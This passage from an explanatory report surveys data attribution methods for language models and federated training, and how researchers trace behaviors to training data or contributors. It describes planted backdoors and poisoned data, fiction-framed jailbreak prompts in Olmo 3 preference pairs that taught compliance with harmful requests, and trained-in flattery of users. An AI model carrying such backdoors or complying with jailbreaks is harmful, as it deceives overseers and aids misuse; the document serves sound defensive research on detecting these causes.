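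The order may not be right. That depends on how much of the curvature in the relevant direction comes from the contributor, which can be far more than its share of the data. Suppose one contributor supplied the only nine examples out of 1,000 that contain a trigger word, and a parameter b affects the output only when the trigger is present. Each of the nine examples pulls b toward 6, and a mild penalty on large parameters pulls it toward 0 with the strength of one example. Training settles at b = 54/10 = 5.4. Removing the contributor would return b to 0, a shift of −5.4. The nine gradients of −0.6 add up to −5.4, and dividing by the curvature of 10 gives an estimated shift of −0.54, which misses nine-tenths of the contributor's effect even though the contributor supplied only 0.9% of the data.

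This example is a simple case of a result that Koh and colleagues prove for copies of a single training example. They show that the shortfall is large when few of the remaining examples point in the same direction, as is the case for a backdoor from a single source. The contributor would still rank first here, because nobody else's data affect b, but its score would greatly understate its effect.

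Replacing H with the curvature of only the remaining data corrects much of the error. In the example with two sixes, the gradients add up to −7.2, and dividing by the three remaining zeros' total curvature of 3 gives the exact change, −2.4. This correction, called a Newton step, is exact whenever the loss is quadratic. Koh and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation because every group needs its own inverse. This matters less in joint training, where an investigator may need to examine only a few contributors.

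Adding up influence scores makes the estimate for contributors A and B together equal to the estimate for A plus the estimate for B, so the estimated interaction between them is always zero. The scores therefore cannot show whether either contributor's bad documents would have been enough to produce the behavior or both contributors' were needed.

### Approximating the curvature

A model with 100 million parameters, which is small for a language model, has a Hessian H with 10 quadrillion entries. At four bytes each, they would fill 40 petabytes. Koh and Liang avoid writing the matrix down because multiplying H by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and repeating such multiplications approximates H⁻¹q. The investigator computes this once per behavior, then takes its dot product with the gradient of each training example. Even this is slow for large language models, so most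 later methods replace H with something simpler.

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. The score is then the dot product of the training example's gradient and the behavior's gradient. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes the same comparison at several points during training. For example, if the bad answer's gradient is (2, −1) and a training example's gradient is (3, 1), their dot product is 5. A training step on that example with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the loss on the bad answer by about 0.05. TracIn adds up these amounts over the steps that used the example, or approximates the sum using models saved during training. The total includes the immediate effect of each step, but not how later steps strengthen or undo it.

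Storing a full gradient for every training example would also take too much space. Researchers multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to a much shorter list while roughly preserving dot products. They can store the short lists once and reuse them for every behavior. Sindlinger and colleagues also scale every list to the same length so that a few examples with huge gradients do not dominate. This helps with ranking, but the scores become cosines between −1 and 1 and no longer estimate an amount of change, so adding them up over a contributor's records would not give that contributor's effect on a refusal rate.

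*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduces TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the shortened gradients. It multiplies every pair of entries within each gradient and averages the products across examples. It uses this average to give less weight to directions in which many examples have large gradients. TrackStar also mixes in the same average for the test queries, to suppress whatever the queries have in common, such as a shared template. Its developers applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and scored each of 365 million training passages.

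K-FAC stays closer to the real Hessian. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which never has negative curvature. It estimates this matrix from answers sampled from the model's own predictions, whereas TrackStar uses the answers in the training data. K-FAC also treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its block of the matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC approximates that block with two matrices of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The approximation would be accurate if the inputs and those gradients were independent, which they generally aren't. EK-FAC partly corrects for this by remeasuring the curvature along the main directions K-FAC found, which takes another pass over the data.

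The calculation also works in reverse, because H is symmetric and so q · H⁻¹g equals g · H⁻¹q. The second form describes how a training step on the bad output affects the loss on a training example. DABGO, the method introduced in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026), uses this symmetry. It makes two copies of the model and takes ten steps on each, making the output more likely in one copy and less likely in the other. It then ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

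DABGO divides each step by a curvature estimate with one number per parameter. Computing this estimate from the examples' gradients takes one pass over the training data. After that, scoring an example requires only its loss under the two copies. In federated learning, contributors could compute their own shares of the curvature estimate. The coordinator could then send out both copies and let each contributor score its own records without handing them over, although it would have to trust the scores it received. The ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so it mixes examples that pushed the model toward the output with examples that pushed it away.

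### Following the whole training run

Other methods drop the assumption of a true minimum and ask how a change at one training step carries through all the later ones. Suppose that z appeared in step t, and that training ended after step T − 1. Leaving out a constant for the batch size, the standard estimate is

change in f from removing z at step t = η × q · (I − ηH(T−1)) × … × (I − ηH(t+1)) × g

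Here η (eta) is the learning rate, g is the gradient of z at step t, q is the gradient of the behavior at the end, I is the identity matrix, and H(t+1) is the Hessian for the batch in step t + 1. Each factor in parentheses represents how one later step shrinks or preserves the original change. Researchers call this calculation unrolling.

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step multiplies the change by 0.9, so about 35% of it remains after ten steps and 0.5% after 50. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% remains after 50 steps. An early contributor's influence can therefore last much longer in directions with low curvature.

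Plain unrolling requires the parameters from every training step. According to Bae and colleagues, by 2024 no one had applied it exactly to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. They used six saved models. The segments can match the stages of training, so an investigator can estimate the effect of data that a contributor supplied only in the first stage.

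SOURCE also corrects the influence function for training that stopped early. The influence function divides the gradient by the curvature, while SOURCE multiplies it by a factor that, over a segment of 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, cannot exceed 100 × 0.1 = 10. Where the curvature is 10, both methods multiply the gradient by 0.1. Where the curvature is 0.001, the influence function multiplies it by 1,000, but SOURCE multiplies it by only about 10, because 100 steps are too few to move the parameters any further. With a single segment, SOURCE is nearly the same as an influence function with damping, and the length of training determines the amount of damping.

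*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) attaches a weight to every training example and computes the exact derivative of the final behavior with respect to all the weights at once, working backward from the last training step to the first. This derivative is called a metagradient, which *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes as "a gradient taken through the entire training procedure". One metagradient gives a score for every training example, and adding up the scores in any group estimates that group's effect on the behavior.

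Working backward requires the model's state at every step, in reverse order. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) presents an algorithm called REPLAY that saves a small number of states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. The number of extra runs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a million steps, REPLAY could keep roughly 300 states at a time and do the equivalent of four training runs. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC and REPLAY to guide data collection for imitation learning, in which a system learns from demonstrations.

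The reruns must reproduce the original exactly, so MAGIC needs the starting state, the order of the data and every other random choice. Its results apply to one particular model, which is what the doctor with the migraine question needs. Giving an example a weight of zero also avoids a problem with reusing a random seed, because the example keeps its place in its batch and the other batches don't change. Nothing takes the removed party's place, so parties who agreed on a different comparison, such as giving the other contributors more weight, would need a different calculation.

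MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, and many standard training procedures do not. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point can be enough to fix this, but the method then cannot account for data used in those steps. This matters less when the contributors start with a model that someone else has already trained.

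An exact derivative does not remove the group-size error. The derivative already calculated for 0, 0, 0, 6, 6 is exact, and it still gives −1.44 instead of −2.4. Ilyas and Engstrom report that their predictions are nearly perfect when they remove 1% of the data but less accurate when they remove 20%, the average share among five contributors.

| Method | How it treats curvature | What an investigator needs | Main cost |
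|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores it | Final model, training data | One gradient per example |
| TracIn | Ignores it | Several saved models, learning rates, training data | One gradient per example for each saved model |
| TrackStar | Averages products of shortened gradients | Final model, training data | One gradient per example, plus a pass to estimate curvature |
| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | Final model, training data | One or two passes to estimate curvature, then a full-size gradient per example |
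| DABGO | One number per parameter | Final model, training data | One pass to estimate curvature, then 20 training steps and two losses per example for each output |
| SOURCE | As EK-FAC, averaged within segments | A few saved models, learning rates, training data | EK-FAC's cost times the number of saved models |
| MAGIC | Exact at every step | A complete, repeatable record of training | 3 to 5 times the cost of training, per behavior |

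The best method depends partly on how many behaviors the parties want to trace. MAGIC requires more computation for each additional behavior, while the methods that store shortened gradients do most of their computation in advance. For a single output of a small image classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom found that EK-FAC was 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC.

All of these methods also need the training data. In federated learning, that data stays with the contributors, so they would have to compute the gradients themselves unless the coordinator uses scores based on the updates it receives.

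### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied errors in unrolling. They removed an example from a single training step, retrained from there, and compared the actual change in the loss with unrolling's estimate. They attribute the errors to a mismatch between the formula and the training procedure, to the approximation itself, and, to a small extent, to hardware effects such as rounding.

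The worst mismatch concerned the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The unrolling formula above assumes plain gradient steps. Most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and divides each parameter's step by the square root of the second average. Removing an example from a batch therefore changes the step size as well as the direction, and the running averages carry both changes into later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a formula that follows these averages. For a GPT-2 language model trained with a low learning rate, it raised the rank correlation between estimated and real effects from 0.48 to 0.84. (A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical.)

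The remaining error came mostly from treating the effect of each step as linear. It grew with the learning rate, because larger steps move further from the point where the linear approximation is accurate, and with the number of remaining steps, because the errors accumulate. On a small image classifier with a high learning rate, the corrected formula reached a rank correlation of only 0.09.

In joint training, scores are therefore less reliable for data used early in the run than for data used late. If hospital A took part in the first rounds and hospital B in the last, A's scores would be much noisier. Deng and colleagues also derived a warning signal for large errors that requires no retraining. In their tests on two small networks, it had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual size of the error. An investigator could use it to decide which scores to disregard.

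MAGIC differentiates through the optimizer used in the training run, so it avoids this mismatch. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC, and their experiments removed only one example from one step. Removing a contributor that supplied data in every round is a far larger change, and a linear approximation predicts its effect less accurately.

### Tracing a disposition

The derivation allows f to be any number that has a gradient, not just the loss on one output. For example, f can be an average over many prompts, which requires no more metagradients in MAGIC than a single output does. The flattery score described earlier does not qualify, because the model writes a response and a separate grader then scores the text, and no gradient passes through those steps. An investigator could instead collect 200 flattering responses and use the model's average loss on them.

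However, the loss covers every token, and most tokens in a flattering response concern its topic. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that scores based on a single test output favor training examples with similar wording over examples that teach the same tendency. They replace the loss with a measurement taken inside the model.

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, as the model processes text. Researchers can often find a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait. For flattery, one way is to train a simple classifier to distinguish flattering from ordinary responses by their activations, then use the classifier's weights as the direction, v. The strength of the trait in a text is the dot product of v and the activations. For example, if the activations are (3, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 1.8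 + 0.8 = 2.6. Concept Influence uses this number as f and leaves the rest of the influence formula unchanged, with EK-FAC for the curvature. The choice of direction matters as much as the choice of grader did. If v also picks up ordinary politeness, contributors of polite text will get high scores.

Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula in stages. They first ignore the curvature. Next they ignore how a parameter change made for one text affects the activations for another. What remains is a measure of whether fitting the training example would push the activations along v. They approximate this with the projection difference:

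v · (activations for the training response − activations for the model's own response)

The crudest version, the vector filter, omits the model's own response and computes only v · (activations for the training response). For 1,000 training examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the projection difference took 142 seconds, and the vector filter took 57 seconds.

With these simplifications, the vector filter essentially checks whether a contribution contained flattery, not whether it caused the model to flatter. Suppose a training response has a flattery strength of 5, and the model would already have answered the same prompt with a strength of 4.8. The filter gives the response a score of 5, although training on it would teach the model almost nothing new about flattery. The projection difference gives it 0.2. If another response has a strength of 4 and the model's own answer has a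 strength of 1, the filter gives it 4 and the projection difference gives it 3.

Representation gradient tracing (RepT) also works with activations but needs no predefined direction. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) start from a prompt and the undesirable response to it. They build a signature by joining two lists of numbers from one layer. The first is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which should summarize what the user asked. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which indicates how the activations would have to change to begin that response. They compute the same kind of signature for every training example and rank the examples by its cosine similarity to the original.

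Li and colleagues choose the layer whose activations differ most from those of the previous layer, or the last layer if none stands out. After finding a suspicious training example, they compare gradients token by token to see which words account for the match. This comparison could help a hospital find a trigger phrase in a long record. Because the signature uses only the first token of the response, it may be less suited to a behavior that emerges gradually over a long answer.

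RepT's score measures resemblance, not the estimated effect of retraining, so a matching document would score just as high even if the model had never trained on it. Influence functions applied to the final model have a similar limitation, because putting an unused document's gradient into the formula gives the estimated effect of adding that document. Someone must therefore show that a document was in the training data before its score can count against the contributor.

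## How well does data attribution work on language models?

Researchers test attribution scores either by checking whether the top-ranked training examples contain anything that could have taught the behavior, or by changing those examples, retraining the model and measuring the behavior again. Retraining takes more compute, but it comes much closer to showing whether the model would have behaved differently without a contributor's data, which is what an accused contributor would want to know.

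### Grammar and facts

To test attribution scores against a known answer, Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with and without the sentences that showed a pattern or fact. If only the model trained on the full text collection passed a test question, they treated the removed sentences as the source of its ability and checked whether the scores pointed to them. They used GPT-2 models, which are tiny by current standards, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

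One of the four patterns concerns words like "anymore", which normally need a negation. "I'm not playing anymore" is correct, but "I'm playing anymore" is not. The full model, trained on 5.6 billion tokens, preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time. Removing sentences with the pattern from the training data lowered this to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Facts were much harder to isolate. The researchers selected 3,221 facts whose two names, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia. The full model got 20.5% of them right, or about 660. Retraining without the sentences the researchers could match to these facts removed only 261 of them, and did not reveal a source for the other 400 or so.

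For each ability that did depend on the removed sentences, the researchers scored about 5 million sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, and examined the ten highest-ranked. For words that can follow "there are" ("few cars", but not "all cars"), up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern. The highest share was 51% for both words like "anymore" and word order in questions, and 30% for the choice between "himself" and "herself". For facts, the highest share was 35% on general text and 26% on Wikipedia. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

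They also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It found "himself" and "herself" sentences perfectly, matched the best influence method on questions, and did worse on everything else. But the comparison put BM25 at a disadvantage because every method ranked sentences by the difference between their scores for a right and a wrong answer, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". In a keyword search, "Paris" cancels out and only the country affects the ranking. BM25 did substantially better on facts when they used the right answer alone.

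That comparison requires an acceptable answer that differs from the bad one only in the respect that matters, and an investigator may not have one. The influence scores also required the comparison on two of the four grammatical patterns.

Sindlinger and colleagues summarize earlier fact-tracing results, which were no better. Akyurek and colleagues found in 2022 that BM25 outperformed both TracIn and a search based on text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that TrackStar, which they developed, also did worse than BM25 at retrieving passages that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where "fact-supporting documents fall within the top-500 in only 30–55% of cases".

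Among the top ten sentences for Wikipedia facts under K-FAC, 66% named only one of the two things in question and 19% named both. An overlapping 22% had no main verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

Some of these apparent misses may be real causes. Sentences that mention only Paris are far more common than sentences that link it to France, and can teach a model that "Paris" is a likely answer. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical patterns, in which removing influential sentences that lacked the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Influence scores can therefore find data that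 caused a behavior without containing it, which a keyword search would miss.

### Planted data

Attribution is much more accurate when researchers plant the bad data themselves. Li and colleagues mixed a small set of harmful or backdoored examples into a large harmless dataset and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the mixture. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models showed the backdoor behavior in at least 99.2% of tests, and models trained on clean data never did. The researchers compared the attribution method RepT with six older ones, including LESS, which compares gradients after adjusting them for the optimizer.

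| Share of top-ranked examples that were planted (range over three models) | RepT | LESS | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, top 10 | 99–100% | 90–98% | 0–4% |
| Harmful data, top 250 | 97–99% | 24–29% | 10–23% |
| Backdoor, top 10 | 100% | 6–24% | 1–5% |
| Backdoor, top 250 | 100% | 5–8% | 4–6% |

Li and colleagues also contaminated the data with false facts, replacing Ag with Na in one set and Canada with Korea in another. The fine-tuned models repeated the errors in 78% to 87% of tests, compared with 0% for models trained on clean data. They report that RepT can trace this contamination to particular examples and phrases.

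These figures are impressive, but they measure how many planted examples a method found, not the effect of removing them. RepT measures resemblance, and a planted backdoor is an ideal target for it because the bad examples contain a trigger that also appears in the test prompt but not in the rest of the data.

Kowal and colleagues ran a harder test that involved retraining. They built four datasets that were half harmless and half bad, with bad medical advice in one and insecure code in another. Fine-tuning on data like this can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, trained again, and had a language model rate the new model's "evilness" from 0 to 100. Removal substantially lowered the rating in every setting. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets, and approximations of it that take less compute often matched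 ordinary influence functions.

The planted labels were an imperfect standard for judging the methods. Some bad examples were worse than others and had more effect on the retrained model, so a method could be right to rank two planted examples far apart.

Tracing a behavior is easier when researchers have planted its source than in a real investigation, because they know that a source exists and what behavior it produces. The bad examples also resemble one another, and little else in the data teaches the same thing. In Kowal and colleagues' datasets, a random guess had a 50% chance of finding a bad example. A hospital whose model refuses too often would not know whether the cause was one contributor's records, a habit spread across all the contributors, or the starting model.

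In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Lee, Rosser and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, on a 1% sample of its developers' instruction data. Filtering worked in a control experiment with a known bad source, but much less well on ordinary behaviors. Many of these reappeared even when the researchers trained only on coding or reasoning examples. Their best guess is that no small group of examples teaches such behaviors, and that almost any instruction data brings them out by shifting the model into acting as an assistant. Refusal was the main exception.

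If that guess is right, ordinary behaviors may often have several sufficient causes. For example, if five companies each supply instruction data and the finished model is too wordy, a method that identified one of them as the source would be wrong.

### Deleting, repeating and rewriting the top-ranked examples

If influence functions are accurate, deleting the examples that supposedly promote a behavior should weaken it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The behavior was abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise.

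In one experiment, researchers used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on abstention, then took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They deleted the selected examples, counted them twice or rewrote their answers, and retrained from the same starting model with the data in the same order. Deletion and double counting had weak, unstable effects, and sometimes moved abstention in the wrong direction. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the answers moved abstention a lot in the intended direction, and more than rewriting random examples did.

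They repeated the experiment with refusal of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Olmo model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model scored 0.841 without any changes to the data, with higher scores being safer:

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Counted twice | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
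| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting examples from the top of the ranking gave the same result as deleting examples from the bottom. Counting the examples twice had the opposite of the predicted effect for both groups. Differences of a few hundredths may be chance, but that would also count against the method, because deleting the two groups should have had clearly different effects.

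Rewriting the top-ranked examples to comply lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions can identify places in the data where a different answer would have a large effect. Finding these places is useful to a developer who wants to change the model, but it is weak evidence against a contributor. It suggests that the contributor's prompts would have been a good place to teach another behavior, but it doesn't suggest that the contributor's actual answers taught this one.

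Rewriting those top-ranked examples as refusals also worsened the model's score on XSTest, from 0.516 to 0.252. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Different methods give different rankings

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods that use gradients, the model's own activations, embeddings from a separate text model, or word overlap. They fine-tuned seven base models on five datasets each and applied every method to 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

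Methods from different families mostly disagreed. Gradient and embedding rankings were almost uncorrelated. In another test, the researchers used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, only word overlap and embeddings predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy. The pattern was similar for all the models.

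Even the prediction test may make the methods seem more consistent than they are. The test fits a separate rule for each test output, and that rule can reverse the ranking, so two methods with exactly opposite rankings would pass perfectly. Gradient similarity and influence functions predicted each other well, although their rankings hardly correlated on average. Their rankings may agree for some outputs and be reversed for others, which would be alarming if someone used them to assign blame.

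The study does not show which method is right, and two methods could agree because they share a bias. Word overlap, for example, often matched documents because they used the same prompt template. Schoenegger and Roth warn that because the methods disagree, people acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports their claim. Contributors could guard against this by choosing the method, and how to add up its scores, before anyone sees a result.

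### A safety regression in Olmo

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, traced a behavior that nobody had planted in Olmo 3, a model from the nonprofit research institute Ai2. Its paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), examines preference training, a late stage that uses prompts with two responses each, one labeled preferred and the other rejected. The training method studied, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes responses like the preferred ones more likely.

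Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, contains about 260,000 pairs. Ai2 built it alone, but it has some of the variety of a jointly built dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists separate sources of prompts for coding, science, precise instructions and longer conversations, and Ai2 produced the pairs in several ways.

Preference training on Dolci improved general benchmark scores but made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), a separate project, also found that Olmo 3 became less safe during preference training.

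To find the cause, Goodfire's researchers ran the pairs through a model that had not yet undergone preference training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features, many of which match recognizable concepts. They grouped related features and measured how much more common each group was in preferred responses than in rejected ones. These differences accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each group changed after training. Predictions for particular kinds of prompts accounted for only 58%. Many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

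The analysis led to preference pairs in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected response refused. Many of the requests used fiction as an excuse. In one pair, described in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), the preferred response played along with a prompt that set up a fictional world without ethics and told the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. After preference training, the model also tried to help when asked about an illegally modified handgun for a thriller, a request it had refused before.

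Bhalla and colleagues tested three main fixes on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters:

- Data filtering removes the pairs that teach the unwanted behavior.
- Reward shaping keeps the pairs but subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept from the training reward.
- Activation steering adds the concept to the model's activations during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it.

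They also tried inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompt so that the model does not learn to behave that way in general. They dropped it here because it gave no consistent improvement.

Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can at most remove what the pairs teach, while a larger penalty can push the model further in the opposite direction. The filtering experiments matter more for tracing, however, because a penalty can repair a model without showing which data caused the problem.

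In September 2026, Ai2 reported in *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* that Goodfire had traced "part of the regression" to these pairs. The rest could have come from other pairs, or from the general shift toward answering more requests. The models had also refused harmless requests more often before preference training, so some of the same data may have had both a good effect and a bad one.

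Another behavior shows how easily an investigator could blame the wrong data. Dolci included prompts for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. The preferred responses were stories and the rejected ones were refusals, and the trained model became more willing to write such stories. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the matching examples, but preference training still strengthened the behavior somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data for supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage, so preference training had probably amplified something the model had already learned. If different parties had supplied the data for the two stages, an investigator with access only to the preference pairs would have accused the wrong party, or at least the smaller source.

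The fixes were also less effective on narrow behaviors. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce the fish stories, flattery of users who had nonsensical physics theories, recognition of test questions, and invented links on sensitive topics. On average the behaviors declined, but only the decline in invented links was statistically significant.

Goodfire could do this work because Ai2 had published every part of the training and evaluation process. The researchers could compare saved models from before and after preference training to find the stage at which refusals declined, then read the individual preference pairs to see what the data rewarded. With the training recipe, they could change one thing and train again, and with Ai2's evaluation suite they could check whether a fix damaged other abilities. Leon Bergen of Goodfire said that "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed".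 In most federated training, no single party has all of this. Both organizations also have a stake in this account, since Goodfire is building the techniques into its own platform and Ai2 promotes open models.

### From ranking examples to ranking contributors

Of these studies, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) came closest to ranking contributors, in an experiment on OLMo 2 7B. The model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but because of its preference training, it complied in 95% of attempts when the user added "no more than 50 words".

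Xiao and Aranguri built a probe, a direction in the model's activations that captures the difference between complying and refusing on such prompts. They used it to rank all 378,000 preference pairs. Removing the top 30,000, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced harmful responses by 63%. A gradient method and a language model judge achieved smaller reductions, though both did better than the probe when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. The probe cost about $30 to run, the gradient method $320 and the judge $500. On this behavior, at least, ranking examples found data that contributed to the problem.

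Twenty language models had written the responses, so the researchers could also treat each model as a source. They calculated the share of each model's preferred responses that ranked among the top 3,000 pairs. When they removed every pair containing a response from the four models with the highest shares, harmful responses fell by 84%.

That result is encouraging, but it only weakly supports ranking contributors, for two reasons. First, the four ranking methods tested each picked a different set of four models. Second, removing four models also removes a lot of data. If all 20 models had supplied responses equally often, about 37% of pairs would contain a response from at least one of any given four, so some of the 84% may come from removing more data rather than from choosing the right models.

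It is also unclear who the contributor was in this experiment. GPT-4o graded the responses, and the highest-scoring one became the preferred response. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the preferred and rejected labels on the top-ranked pairs, harmful responses fell by 78%. The texts were the same, so the labels determined what the model learned from them. A ranking of the models that wrote the responses would leave out the grader, even though its scores caused compliant responses to be labeled as preferred.

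The ranking of contributors also depends on how their examples' scores are combined. Suppose contributor A supplied 1,000 examples, 50 of them with high scores, and contributor B supplied 100,000, with 2,000 high scores. A ranks first by share of high scores, at 5% against 2%, but B ranks first by number. The share suggests whose data need inspection, while the number is probably a better guide to who had the larger effect. Neither estimates how the model would behave if it were trained without A's or B's data.

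No experiment described here tests whether scores become more reliable when investigators add them up by contributor. Random errors should mostly cancel out. If single scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the average over 10,000 independent examples has a standard error of only 0.01. But adding up scores would not remove errors caused by a contributor's style. Sindlinger and colleagues' scaled scores favored very short sentences, so a hospital that keeps terse notes might rank above one that writes full reports even if their records had the same effect on the model, and more data from that hospital would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

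A ranking of contributors always puts someone first, even if the behavior came from the starting model or from all the contributors equally. To measure how often a method identifies the wrong contributor, researchers would need many joint training runs in which they know who supplied the bad data, including some in which nobody did. The studies of language models described here report how many bad examples a method found or how much a behavior declined after retraining, but not this error rate.

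## How can one participant be singled out in federated training?

Security researchers measure how often a tracing method accuses the wrong contributor, because they plant the attacks themselves and know who was honest. In federated learning, the coordinator never sees the training data, so researchers trace an output to a contributor using the updates each one sends. The methods in this section need the coordinator to receive each update separately, so they don't work under secure aggregation, which *FedAttr* (2026) describes as widespread.

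### Pruning pooled data until the responsible examples remain

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), the forerunner of these methods, works on pooled data. It starts with one misclassified input, the model and all its training data, and looks for the examples that caused the error. It searches for groups because a single poisoned example usually has little effect. In the paper's test of influence functions on a small image classifier with a backdoor, precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples flagged) were both below 69%.

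The method repeats two steps. It first computes a gradient for each training example that shows how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that example, and groups the examples into two clusters with similar gradients. Then it makes the model unlearn one cluster by training it a little further to give every class the same probability on that cluster and the usual answers on the rest. If the loss on the bad answer does not rise, the model did not need that cluster to make the error, so the method discards it and divides the remaining examples.

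In one backdoor experiment, the loss on the bad answer was 0.09, a probability of about 91%. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, while unlearning the poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, a probability of about 0.1%. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall was at least 96.8%.

The method missed some poisoned examples, but they had done little harm, so missing them matters less to someone looking for the cause of a behavior. In a test on face recognition, Shan and colleagues removed the missed photos and repeated the attack. Its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned photos at random.

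Testing whole clusters also helps with overdetermination. If A and B each hold 300 similar bad documents, the documents should have similar gradients and fall into one cluster, so the model unlearns them together. If they were split into two clusters, the method would clear both, because it tests each cluster against the full dataset, where the other cluster is enough to sustain the behavior. Shan and colleagues tried to force such a split by altering the poisoned examples, but the two halves did not move far apart, and recall for a backdoor in a face recognition model stayed near 97%.

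### Scoring contributors by their updates

Jia and colleagues presented FLForensics, a method for federated learning, at NeurIPS 2025. The coordinator saves the shared model and every contributor's update, by default every tenth round. For a small image classifier with 100 contributors, 150 saved rounds took 15 gigabytes. With updates of 2 gigabytes from five companies, as in the OpenFold3 project, 150 saved rounds would take about 1.5 terabytes, plus the saved models.

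Once someone reports a bad output, the coordinator estimates how much each contributor's updates lowered the loss on it. For a small change to the parameters in one round,

fall in loss ≈ −(loss gradient) · (new parameters − old parameters)

Adding this up over the rounds gives roughly the whole fall in the loss. To score contributor i, the coordinator replaces the change in the model with the change that i's update alone would have made:

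s_i = −(sum over saved rounds of learning rate × loss gradient · update_i)

The learning rate here is the factor that multiplies the combined update, and it was 1 in the earlier example of federated averaging. A positive score means the contributor's updates made the bad output more likely. The calculation resembles TracIn but uses a contributor's update in place of a training example's gradient. Like TracIn, it leaves out the influence of later steps.

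The scores measure the direction in which each contributor pushed the model, but not how far the model moved as a result. They leave out the aggregation weights, and Jia and colleagues also scaled every update to the same length in their experiments, so a contributor with 1% of the data can score higher than one with half of it. The scores therefore do not divide the fall in the loss among the contributors. Ignoring the size of updates is sensible for catching attackers, who can make theirs any size. FLForensics found all the attackers whether they multiplied their updates by 0.5 or by 40.

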